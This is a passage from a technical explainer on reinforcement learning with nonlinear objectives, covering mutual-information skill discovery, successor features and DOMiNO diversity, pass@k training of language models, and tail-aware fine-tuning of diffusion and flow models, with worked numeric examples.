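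In the two-branch example, mutual information is 0.62 nats when the first skill goes left and the second goes right, and it is the same when they swap directions. Averaging these two solutions makes both skills go left half the time, so the mutual information is zero.

The problem is non-concave only in the choice of skills. For a fixed set of skills, mutual information is concave in the skill weights p(z), so the best weights are easy to find. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) used this property on small grids in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They found corners of the occupancy polytope by maximising random rewards, 500 or 1,000 for each start state, and then computed the best weights with a standard algorithm.

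### Skills at the corners of a triangle

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) idealises skill discovery in a similar way. Every possible policy is a candidate skill, and learning consists of choosing each one's probability p(z), which is zero for almost all of them.

With three states A, B and C, every distribution of visits is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents spending all the time in one state, and the centre represents an even split. Suppose an agent makes one choice and then stays where it lands, with γ close to 1. It can aim for any one state, reaching it 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It can also avoid C, reaching A or B with equal probability. Aiming for a state gives a point just inside that state's corner, and avoiding C gives the midpoint of the edge from A to B. The occupancy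 polytope is the four-sided figure with these four points as its corners.

| Choice | Visits to A, B, C | KL divergence from an even split | Best weight p(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.460 | 1/3 |
| Aim for B | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.460 | 1/3 |
| Aim for C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.460 | 1/3 |
| Avoid C | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.405 | 0 |

Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) prove that, at every optimum, all the skills with positive weight are equally far from their mean, and no other policy is further away. If one policy were further from the mean than another, shifting weight to it would raise mutual information.

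They also prove that the skills lie at vertices of the polytope, so each is optimal for some fixed reward. Ji and colleagues give a fuller proof. If a skill lay strictly between two other achievable occupancy measures, at least one of those two would be further from the mean, because KL divergence is strictly convex in its first argument.

The number of distinct skills is also limited. With S states, the mean has S − 1 free coordinates, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation, so there are at most S skills unless more than S vertices happen to be equally far from one point. There may be fewer, as in one of the paper's three-state environments, where only two skills had positive weight.

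The polytope can have exponentially many vertices, so S skills may leave most of them out. In the triangle, "avoid C" is the missing vertex. If a later task gives a reward of −1 for each visit to C and 0 elsewhere, that policy earns 0, while the best of the three skills earns −0.1. Identifying the skill from state-action pairs instead of states raises the limit to S × A, but in another three-state example, this variant still found only three of the six vertices.

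These results assume an unrestricted choice among policies. With a fixed number of labels, different sets of skills can tie. If an agent can stay in any of four rooms, two skills that each occupy one room are as distinguishable as two that each split their time between a different pair of rooms. DIAYN's bonus for random actions favours the skills that use two rooms, which are not at vertices. Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) prove that, on gridworlds, the unique optimum of their full objective divides the states evenly among the skills, and each skill visits its share uniformly.

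### The mean as a starting point

Pushing skills apart also puts their mean in a useful place:

max over p(z) of I(S;Z) = min over q of max over d of KL(d ‖ q),

where d ranges over the occupancy polytope. The best q is the mean of the skills. It is like the site for a fire station that minimises the distance to the furthest house. In the triangle it is the even split, and no policy is more than 0.460 nats away.

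Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) use this identity to analyse adaptation to an unknown reward. An agent starts with occupancy measure q, learns the reward r, and moves to a new occupancy measure x. Its loss is the regret of x under r plus a penalty, KL(x ‖ q), for moving away from q. The paper proves that setting q to the mean of the skills' occupancy measures minimises the worst-case loss, which then equals the maximal mutual information.

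There is a short way to see why. Let d⁺ be optimal for the reward. The agent can always move to d⁺, which leaves no regret and costs KL(d⁺ ‖ q). An adversary who picks r(s) = ln(d⁺(s)/q(s)) can stop the agent from doing better, since moving to x then costs at least

KL(d⁺ ‖ q) + KL(x ‖ d⁺).

The worst-case cost is therefore the divergence of the furthest achievable occupancy measure from q, which the mean of the skills minimises.

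### How much does this say about later tasks?

The penalty for moving from one occupancy measure to another is hard to relate to real learning. It corresponds to a gradient step taken directly on the occupancy measure, but a real agent would need to explore the environment to find out how its policy affects which states it visits. The paper calls this model of adaptation idealised.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, object that most practical methods start from one of the learned skills, not from their mean. The starting point matters in the triangle, where the divergence of "avoid C" is 0.405 from the mean but 0.570 from the nearest skill. They add that when more than S vertices are equally far from the mean, two sets of skills can have the same mutual information even though one contains near-duplicates. They propose a separate measure of how distinguishable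 the least distinctive skill is.

Some evidence suggests that starting from a single skill still helps. Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) took the DIAYN skill with the highest task reward on each of three simulated robots and trained it further. All three learned the task faster than from a random initialisation, though the comparison excluded the steps spent discovering the skills.

Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that picks the best skill once it knows the reward. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states, the best skill's return is on average at least about half the mutual information in nats. For the triangle, the guaranteed average is 0.23 and the actual average is 1.03.

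More mutual information does not always mean a better set of skills for this purpose. Ji and colleagues compare two skills that always reach their own targets with three that reach theirs 77% of the time. The pair has higher mutual information, at 0.69 nats against 0.39, but the best skill's average return is higher for the three, at 0.95 against 0.80. This comparison gives the rewards a variance of 2 for the pair and 3 for the three. With a variance of 1 in both cases, the pair would be slightly better, at 0.564 against 0.550. But the conclusion still holds at that variance if the three skills are slightly more reliable. The three skills in the triangle, which succeed 80% of the time, average 0.592 with a mutual information of 0.46 nats.

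The guarantee also assumes that rewards vary equally in every state. If later rewards vary only in ways the skills don't control, choosing among the skills gains nothing, however large the mutual information.

### Distinguishable skills can be almost the same

Mutual information ignores how far apart states are. Suppose each of 1,000 skills takes a robot to a different spot, all within 1 millimetre of the same point. With γ = 0.9, the mutual information is 0.9 ln 1,000 ≈ 6.2 nats, ten times as much as in the two-branch example. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the skills' returns differ by at most 0.0018. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that mutual information can grow without limit while the skills stay inside an arbitrarily small ball.

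Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that a slight difference in states can be enough to tell skills apart. They addressed this with the bonus for random actions, since a skill that acts randomly must stay in states far from those of other skills to remain recognisable. This helps if random actions move the robot by more than the smallest difference the discriminator can detect, which is not guaranteed.

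Replacing p(z | s) with a discriminator's estimate q(z | s) gives a lower bound on mutual information, which falls short by the average KL divergence between the two distributions. A discriminator that has not yet learned to separate two skills assigns each a probability of one half, which makes the reward zero even if the skills already differ. In DIAYN, training the discriminator and training the skills both raise the same bound, so the method avoids the cycling of adversarial games. Its results varied little between random seeds, but there is no proof that it converges with neural networks.

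### Skills that are far apart

Later methods replace KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Under this measure the 1,000 skills are at most 2 millimetres apart. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) rewards each skill for getting as far as possible from its starting state, with an extra term that makes different skills move in different directions.

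Yang and colleagues use the same distance to find the vertices that mutual information misses. In each round, their PWSEP algorithm looks for the policy furthest from every mixture of the skills found so far. Suppose it has found the three aiming skills in the triangle, and that all states are 1 apart. Every mixture of these skills spends at least 10% of its time in C, so "avoid C" is 0.1 from the nearest mixture and becomes the next skill. Yang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds all the vertices, one per round, but there may be far too many to list, and each round requires solving a non-concave problem.

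*METRA* (2023) is a more scalable method. It learns a map φ from states to points in a space, where states one step apart should map to points at most 1 apart. If this holds, the distance between two points cannot exceed the number of steps between their states. Each skill is a direction z in this space, and the reward for a step from s to s′ is (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, the progress in that direction.

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information can explain most of METRA's success. In practice, METRA enforces the limit on step length only on average. After 20 million steps with a simulated four-legged robot, the mean squared step length on the map was 0.9884, but individual steps varied. With this looser constraint, training the map approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. The skills' reward leaves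 out one term of that bound, and Zheng and colleagues find that this term discourages exploration.

Their own method, contrastive successor features, trains the map directly on the bound and omits the same term from the reward. It performed roughly as well as METRA over six tasks and ten random seeds. When they put the term back, so that skills were trained to maximise mutual information alone, the method failed to discover skills. Mutual information was therefore enough to learn the map, but learning the skills still required a reward that favours travelling far.

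*Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) still describes mutual information as the typical objective, while *COLLIE* (2026) singles out distance-maximising methods as outstanding. Neither objective accounts for which differences between skills matter to users. *COLLIE* and related work therefore add prior knowledge or human feedback, for instance to steer skills towards regions that people prefer.

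## How can a set of good but different policies be trained?

Skills that an agent discovers without a reward may be useless for a given task. Often a designer already has a task and wants several good ways of doing it, in case one stops working. A robot trained to use several gaits may still walk after a motor fails. Training such a set of policies requires a measure of how differently two policies behave and a limit on how much return the agent may give up to make them differ.

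### Successor features

Let φ(s,a) be a short list of numbers that describes a state-action pair, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy's successor features as the expected discounted sum of these numbers. With the usual factor 1 − γ,

ψ = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ] = Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) φ(s,a).

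Successor features, ψ, are a linear summary of the occupancy measure. If every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere, ψ is the occupancy measure itself. Each entry of ψ is the return for a fixed reward function, so an agent can learn it the way it learns a value function.

If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = w·φ, a policy's return is w·ψ. For two policies,

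|w·ψ₁ − w·ψ₂| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖,

with equality when w points along ψ₁ − ψ₂. The distance between two policies' successor features is thus the largest difference in return that any such reward with ‖w‖ = 1 can produce.

### Diversity belongs to the whole set

A fixed reward evaluates each policy separately, so training several policies on the same reward does nothing to make them differ. Diversity is a function F(d₁, …, dₙ) of all the policies' occupancy measures, and each policy's shadow reward depends on the occupancy measures of the others.

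Even the simplest measure of the diversity of two policies, ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖², is nonlinear in their occupancy measures. Like mutual information, it is convex in them, so maximising it is not a convex reinforcement learning problem.

### How DOMiNO works

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, maximise diversity subject to a constraint on the task reward r_e:

⟨r_e, dᵢ⟩ ≥ α v\*  for every policy i.

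Here v\* is the best achievable return and α is a fraction such as 0.9. The first policy trains only on the task, and its return is the estimate of v\*.

The basic diversity objective uses each policy's distance ℓᵢ to its nearest neighbour j in the set:

½ Σᵢ ℓᵢ²,  where ℓᵢ = min over j ≠ i of ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖.

Differentiating policy i's own term gives its diversity reward,

rᵢ(s,a) = φ(s,a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ).

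This is the apprenticeship-learning reward with the opposite sign, and it pays for whatever policy i already does more than its neighbour.

A second version is modeled on the Van der Waals forces between atoms, which repel at short distances and attract at longer ones. The objective becomes Σᵢ (½ℓᵢ² − ⅕ℓᵢ⁵/ℓ₀³), which multiplies the reward by 1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³. This factor is positive when ℓᵢ is below the target distance ℓ₀, zero at ℓ₀ and negative above it.

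Finally, each policy trains on the reward u·r_e + (1 − u)·rᵢ. The weight u is a Lagrange multiplier for the minimum-return constraint, as in the earlier constrained problems, but it stays between 0 and 1.

### One step with three policies

Suppose a two-legged robot chooses a stance at every step: left foot down, right foot down, both or neither. The two features record whether each foot is down. The reward is 1 for every step with at least one foot down, and α is 0.9.

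| Policy | Successor features | Nearest policy | Distance | ψᵢ − ψⱼ | Factor for ℓ₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (task only) | (0.50, 0.50) | 2 | 0.25 | not used | not used |
| 2 | (0.65, 0.30) | 1 | 0.25 | (0.15, −0.20) | 0.875 |
| 3 | (0.20, 0.90) | 1 | 0.50 | (−0.30, 0.40) | 0 |

Suppose policy 2 spends 60% of its time on the left foot, 25% on the right, 5% on both and 10% on neither. Its return is 0.9, exactly the minimum. Under the basic objective, its diversity reward is 0.15 for the left foot, −0.20 for the right, −0.05 for both and 0 for neither.

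A gradient step of size 0.5 that keeps the sum of the four shares at one changes them to 68.75%, 16.25%, 3.75% and 11.25%. The successor features move to (0.725, 0.20), and the distance from policy 1 grows from 0.25 to 0.375. But the return drops to 0.8875, so the weight on the task reward has to rise. A weight of about 3% would have been enough to keep the return at 0.9, and the distance would still have reached 0.37.

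With attraction and a target distance of 0.5, policy 2 receives 87.5% of the same diversity reward. Policy 3 is already at the target distance, so it receives none.

The reward formula ignores the fact that moving policy i also changes the distances of any policies that have i as their nearest neighbour. Leaving this out helps. Suppose a single feature ranges from 0 to 1. Three policies at 0, 0.5 and 1 score 0.375 on the basic objective, but two policies at 0 and one at 1 score 0.5, so maximising it exactly would produce duplicates. For a middle policy at 0.3, the full gradient points towards 0, whereas DOMiNO's reward pushes the policy towards the middle.

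### Experiments with simulated robots

Zahavy and colleagues (2022) tested DOMiNO on a simulated two-legged walker and on a dog with 38 action dimensions, using joint positions and velocities as features. With ten policies and α = 0.9, the walker learned to stand on both legs or on either one, to lift the free leg forwards or backwards, to spread its legs and to stamp.

The measure of diversity was the distance from each policy to the nearest other policy. In the standing task, α and ℓ₀ controlled return and diversity almost independently. Using fixed weights for the two rewards instead tended to produce sets that were good or diverse, but not both. Lowering α usually increased diversity, but not always in the walking task, perhaps because half-walking is less stable than walking.

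The adaptation experiments changed the walker's body or its dynamics, or repeatedly disabled two joints. Each of the ten policies ran ten times in the changed environment, and the best one then ran 40 more times. The chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task when the changes were small, and its return was 1.5 to 2 times that policy's when they were large.

The best of ten policies trained only on the task did no better than a single policy, so the diversity mattered, not just the chance to pick from ten. SMERL, a rival method that adds a diversity reward only while the return is high enough, performed about as well once its extra weight was tuned.

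### Policies for the worst-case reward

An earlier method produces diverse policies without asking for diversity. Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, consider an agent that will learn the reward w·φ only after training, and will then use the best policy in its set. The set should maximise the return under the least favourable w of length at most 1:

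min over w of maxᵢ w·ψᵢ.

The algorithm starts with one policy. In each round it finds the reward on which the current set of policies performs worst, trains an optimal policy for that reward, and adds that policy to the set. The set's worst-case performance strictly improves each round until a new policy no longer helps, and then the algorithm stops.

By the minimax theorem, the value of a set is minus the length of the shortest ψ that any mixture of its policies can produce. The algorithm therefore solves a convex reinforcement learning problem, maximising the concave utility F(d) = −‖ψ‖ with a variant of Frank-Wolfe that reweights all policies in every round. It also follows that once no single policy improves the worst case, no other set can do better.

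In the two-branch example, with one feature per state, "always left" alone has a worst-case value of −0.906. Adding "always right" raises this to −0.644, the best possible. The value is negative because the reward may penalise every state.

In a gridworld with several kinds of item, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues also averaged returns over 500 random rewards. Their method reached an average return of 0.1 with four policies, while sets trained on random rewards or on one feature at a time needed seven or nine policies.

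Barreto and colleagues let the agent choose, in each state, the action with the highest value under any policy in the set. The resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the set, and can be better because the agent can switch between them during a run.

### A team of chess players

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) applied DOMiNO's attract-and-repel reward to AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. One network represented ten players. The features used to compare them were the locations of the pieces and the castling rights, so players counted as different if their pieces spent time on different squares. Player 0 trained only to win, and the others combined the reward for winning with the attract-and-repel reward, using a fixed weight.

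The players castled at different times and preferred different openings. The team trained on the same total number of games as an ordinary AlphaZero, and they played each other from 74 openings:

| Who plays for the team | Elo advantage over AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| Player 0 | 29.6 |
| A player chosen for each opening from results in other games | 50.3 |
| The best player for each opening, known in hindsight | 60.3 |

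Results were less consistent on puzzles designed to confuse computers. With the largest search budget, choosing a player by its search statistics solved 9 percentage points more of one set of 200 hard puzzles than player 0 did. The gain was under 2 points on two larger sets, and there was none on the two smallest. An oracle that always picked a successful player would have solved many more puzzles, so part of the difficulty is recognising which player is right.

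A team also searches more than one player does. To control for this, Zahavy and colleagues (2023) let player 0 repeat its search with different random seeds, and the diverse team still solved more puzzles. Independently trained copies of AlphaZero also complemented one another, but each copy requires a full training run.

### Later methods

*Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2023) gives DOMiNO several constraints, which can be strict for reaching the target and moving safely but looser for style. The policies transferred from simulation to a real four-legged robot, which crossed obstacles in different ways.

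*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) trains one policy that accepts a requested feature vector, instead of spreading out a fixed number of policies. A user might ask for the left foot to touch the ground 10% of the time and the right foot 60%. The agent maximises return while keeping its average features close to the request. On six simulated tasks, this gave 15% more diverse behaviours and 38% higher performance than other methods.

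Training all policies together also creates many constraints, because every pair has to stay apart. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that training one policy at a time can achieve at least the same total return if the required distance between policies is halved. Suppose a jointly trained set keeps its policies at least δ apart, and the sequential method requires only δ/2. By the triangle inequality, each policy already found can rule out at most one member of the joint set. In round i, at least one of the i best members is therefore still available, so the new policy can earn at least as much as the i-th best member. Summed over all rounds, the return is no lower than that of the joint set.

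*Dual-Force* (Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius, 2025) adapts the attract-and-repel objective to fixed datasets. It reweights the recorded data to estimate each policy's successor features, and replaces the minimum return with a limit on how far each policy's state visits can diverge from an expert's. In simulation, when a fence blocked one side of an obstacle, several of the learned policies outperformed a policy trained only to imitate the expert.

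*Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent can learn approximate successor features with almost sure convergence under standard stability conditions.

### Does diversity depend on the chosen features?

The distance between two policies depends on the features used to describe them. It reflects only the differences that the features record, including trivial ones. It also depends on the units, so measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres can make that length dominate the distance.

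Using the full occupancy measure avoids choosing features but, like mutual information, ignores how far apart states are. Fu and colleagues object to occupancy-based measures for this reason and compare states by an explicit distance instead.

Using position as a feature also takes distance into account, but averaging it can make different behaviors look the same. A robot that divides its time equally between −1 and 1 has the same average position as one that stands still at 0. Adding the squared position as a feature would distinguish the two, and so would recording how often each feature value occurs. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes an existing extension of successor features that does the latter.

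Another option is to learn the features. Zahavy and colleagues (2022) compared joint observations with features from inside the agent's own network:

| Diversity measured in | Trained on observations | Trained on learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Learned features | 2.14 | 2.35 |

Each set did only modestly better on its own measure. This is encouraging, though the observations already described the body compactly. Zahavy and colleagues (2022) and Grillotti and colleagues warn that diversity in raw pixels may not be meaningful.

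*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) derives features that are optimal for the return on later tasks, for agents that stay close to a reference policy. It does not determine which differences in behaviour matter to a designer, and in practice designers still decide this by hand. Kolev and colleagues used joint positions to obtain different walking heights, and body velocities to obtain different routes round an obstacle, so they had to know in advance what kind of variety they wanted.

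## Where do nonlinear objectives enter the training of language and image models?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the occupancy measure amounts to a probability for each possible response. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, but designers often add a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from a reference model (usually the model before this training), and both terms are nonlinear in the probabilities.

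### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

With a reference policy π_ref and a penalty weight β, the objective is

F(d) = ⟨r, d⟩ − β Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) ln( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ).

The policy is a ratio of occupancies, d(s,a)/d(s), so the second term, a KL divergence averaged over the visited states, is not linear in d, and F is concave. If the reference policy is uniform, the penalty becomes an entropy bonus for action choices, up to a constant. Bagatella and colleagues therefore class entropy-regularised reinforcement learning as convex reinforcement learning.

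This nonlinearity is milder than that of state entropy because the penalty for each visit to a state depends only on the policy in that state, not on how often the agent goes there. A version of Bellman's equation therefore still holds.

The optimum has a simple form. Let p(x) be the probability of response x, and define

p\*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

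Σₓ p(x) r(x) − β KL(p ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p\*).

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero only at p = p\*. The best policy is therefore the reference multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. If, in the two-branch example, a run to the left has a total reward of 1, a run to the right has a reward of 0, and the penalty applies to the choice at the start, then with a uniform reference and β = 1 the optimal probability of going left is p = e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. With β = 0.1 it is about 0.99995, and without the penalty it would be 1.

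Differentiating F gives the shadow reward, r(s,a) − β ln(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)). In practice, the algorithm computes the log-ratio under the current policy and subtracts β times it from the reward for each sampled action. At p = 0.8 and β = 1, the shadow reward is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 for left and 0.92 for right, so the agent shifts toward choosing right. At p = 0.73, the shadow reward is 0.62 for both actions.

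### Scoring several attempts together

Pass@k, the K-trial objective mentioned earlier, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is concave in q.

For a single problem, raising q always raises pass@k, so the best policies are the same as for pass@1. The difference appears when one policy has to serve several problems. Suppose each of two methods solves half of the problems, the halves do not overlap, and the model cannot tell which half a problem belongs to. If it uses the first method with probability p, then

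pass@1 = 0.5 and pass@2 = 0.5 + p(1 − p).

Pass@1 is the same for every p, but pass@2 is 0.75 at p = 0.5 and 0.5 at p = 1. With four attempts, an even split solves 94% of the problems.

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) train language models on this objective. They sample n responses to a problem and consider every subset of k. A response's reward is the fraction of these subsets that contain both it and at least one correct response. With n = 4 and k = 2, a correct response always gets 0.5. An incorrect one gets 0.17 if one of the four is correct, 0.33 if two are, and 0.5 if three are. The advantage of being correct therefore shrinks to zero as the problem gets easier, and training concentrates on harder problems. But if no response is correct, all the rewards are zero, so the model still has to succeed occasionally to learn.

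Walder and Karkhanis derive the method by counting subsets, not from convex reinforcement learning, so the link is only in the formula. They tested it on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open models from 2024, with 16 samples per problem. The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved:

| Model and task | Trained for pass@1: pass@1 | Trained for pass@1: pass@16 | Trained for pass@8: pass@1 | Trained for pass@8: pass@16 |
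|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 42.6 | 20.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7 | 61.0 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 | 72.8 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 3.3 | 8.0 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

In mathematics and coding, training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by a few points but raised pass@16 by more. On the puzzles, ordinary training stalled, while training for pass@8 improved both measures. Starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps avoided the loss in pass@1 and still kept pass@k higher for every larger k tested.

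An entropy bonus was a poor substitute, raising Gemma 2 9B's pass@16 on mathematics only from 42.6% to 44.0%. This is probably because random token choices need not produce different solution methods.

### General utilities for image and molecule generators

A diffusion model generates an image or a molecule by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A flow model moves the noise along a learned velocity field. Either can be treated as a policy, with the partly formed sample and the time as the state and the direction of movement as the action. The distribution of finished samples is then the state distribution at the last step.

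De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Maximum Entropy Manifold Exploration via Diffusion Models*, maximise the entropy of this distribution without leaving the region that a pretrained model covers. They build explicitly on Hazan and colleagues' work. Their algorithm, S-MEME, repeatedly fine-tunes the model with the shadow reward −ln p(x), plus a KL penalty towards the previous version. By the formula above, an exact step with penalty weight η gives

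p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) · exp(−ln p_old(x)/η) = p_old(x)^(1 − 1/η).

If two possible outputs have probabilities of 80% and 20%, η = 2 changes them to 67% and 33% after one step and 59% and 41% after two, while η = 1 makes them equal in one step. In a real model each step is approximate, so the paper uses several.

The density p(x) of an image is very hard to compute, but some fine-tuning methods need only the gradient of the reward with respect to x, which here is −∇ₓ ln p(x). A diffusion model already learns the vector ∇ₓ ln p(x), called the score, to remove noise.

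Three rounds with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the prompt "A creative architecture" produced more complex and unusual buildings. The paper describes the match between image and prompt as preserved, but its score for this fell from 22.3 to 19.9. The other main measure was distance from the original model's images, which can grow even if the new images are no more varied.

In *Flow Density Control*, De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) extend the same loop to any differentiable utility and to penalties other than KL, again drawing on convex and general-utility reinforcement learning. They use "linear" only for expected reward with a KL penalty, though they note that the penalty itself is nonlinear. If the steps are exact and the objective is concave and suitably smooth, the result after K rounds falls short of the optimum by at most order 1/K. For other objectives, the method is guaranteed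 to converge to a stationary point.

Two of the paper's goals use the tails of the reward distribution, one averaging the worst outputs and the other the best. The average of the best is concave and the average of the worst is not, though the paper lists them the other way round. Suppose one model always scores 1 and another always scores 0. In an equal mixture, the worst half of the outputs averages 0, but concavity requires at least 0.5. The best half averages 1, which meets the requirement. The 1/K guarantee can therefore apply when the goal is to find exceptional outputs, but not when it is to avoid bad ones.

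Flow Density Control outperformed expected-reward training on the worst samples in one small test and on the best samples in another. In a two-dimensional example with narrow strips of very high cost, maximising expected reward raised the average cost of the worst 1% of samples from 262.5 to 288.2, while two rounds of Flow Density Control reduced it to 90.0. In a test of designing low-energy molecules, the method's top 0.2% averaged a score of 41.8, against 39.7 for expected-reward training, but its overall average was lower (27.5 against 29.1).

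### Faster methods from 2026

Flow Density Control needs a full fine-tuning run in every round. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, reduce this to one run for tail goals. The average reward of the worst share b of outputs equals

max over t of { t − E[max(t − r, 0)]/b }.

For a given threshold t, this objective is an expected reward with a KL penalty, so its optimum has a closed form. The method finds the best t using samples from the pretrained model, then fine-tunes once with the fixed reward −max(t − r, 0)/b. A fixed reward is enough only because the KL penalty remains and the method has already found the right threshold.

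The search over t can have false peaks, although Wang and colleagues state that it is a concave problem, which would rule them out. Suppose half of a model's images score 0 and half score 1, and the goal is to improve the worst fifth with β = 1. Cutting the share of images that score 0 to 30% incurs a KL penalty of 0.08 but leaves the worst fifth at 0. Cutting it to 0.7% gives a net score of 0.31. The search therefore has two peaks, at t = 0 and t = 1, and a gradient method may stop at the wrong one. The same happens when the scores fall in two narrow clusters. The problem is easy to fix because t is a single number.

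Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov (2026), in *Fenchel Tilting*, check every observed reward as a possible threshold. For concave utilities in general, they find the optimal distribution before any training, using the same conjugate as the game against a reward player. This gives each stored sample from the pretrained model a weight, and ordinary training on the weighted samples then fits the new model. On an image task this took 0.2 GPU-days, compared with 2.8 to 3.6 for the alternatives. The method can only reweight what the pretrained model already generates.

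Published comparisons disagree about which method is best. On drug-like molecules, Wang and colleagues report a higher average for the top 10% with their method than with Flow Density Control (183 against 173, with wide error margins). Bobrin and colleagues reconstructed the task and found the opposite order, with 91 for Wang and colleagues' method and 98 for Flow Density Control. Bobrin and colleagues' own method scored 95, about the same as the untrained model. The reductions in computation are better established than the gains in quality.

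A model trained to generate unusual molecules also generates more invalid ones. Another successor, *Verifier-Constrained Flow Expansion for Discovery Beyond the Data* (De Santi, Protopapas and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by alternating steps that increase entropy with steps that remove outputs rejected by an automatic checker. On drug-like molecules, this raised the diversity score from 476 to 529 and the share of valid molecules from 72% to 82%. Flow Density Control reached a diversity score of 508, with 66% valid.

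### Does reward training narrow a model's outputs?

The formulas suggest that maximising pass@1 can reduce variety and so lower pass@2. In the two-method example, suppose the first method solves 51% of the problems and the second solves the other 49%. Maximising pass@1 then means always using the first method (p = 1), which lowers pass@2 from 0.75 at an even split to 0.51. With an even reference, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 keeps p at 0.55, but with β = 0.01 p rises to 0.88. The penalty preserves variety only if β is large compared with the differences in reward.

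*POPE* (2026) describes a related effect called ray interference, in which training a model on problems it can already solve may make it less likely to find correct answers to other problems.

Walder and Karkhanis found that models trained for larger k kept their responses more varied and solved more of the training problems at least once. But their results compare only training objectives and don't include the models before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether training for pass@1 reduced pass@16 or raised it less than training for larger k did.

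The image experiments do compare the trained models with the original. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a reward learned from human preferences, and measured diversity by how different the images for a prompt would look to people. Maximising expected reward with a KL penalty lowered diversity from 0.350 to 0.306. Improving the worst fifth of images lowered it further, to 0.289, which they attribute to the removal of varied but poor images. In Bobrin and colleagues' tests, expected-reward training lowered diversity from 0.33 to 0.30, while their own method reached 0.35 with a higher average reward. Training therefore often reduced diversity in these tests, but higher reward didn't require it.

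In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the usual KL penalty, which penalises changes in the steps that produce an image even if the final distribution stays the same. They add a term that depends directly on that distribution. Its derivative is a shadow reward, although they derive it from the calculus of variations instead of convex reinforcement learning.

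One version lowers an image's reward in proportion to its similarity to the average of its group. If 80% of the images are of one kind and 20% are of an entirely different kind, each common image loses 0.8 times a chosen weight, and each rare image loses 0.2 times that weight. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, this increased diversity by up to 29% compared with KL-penalised training at the same reward.

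## Does a reward that changes during learning show that scalar reward suffices?

The similarity penalty for image models gives the learner a single number for each image, although the designer's goal concerns the whole distribution of images. The Frank-Wolfe method, the game against a reward player and policy gradients with a shadow reward work the same way. It conflates three separate claims to read the title of Zahavy and colleagues' *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* as saying that such methods show that scalar reward is enough to specify goals.

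### Three claims about reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that everything we call a goal or purpose "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal that the agent receives.

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment.

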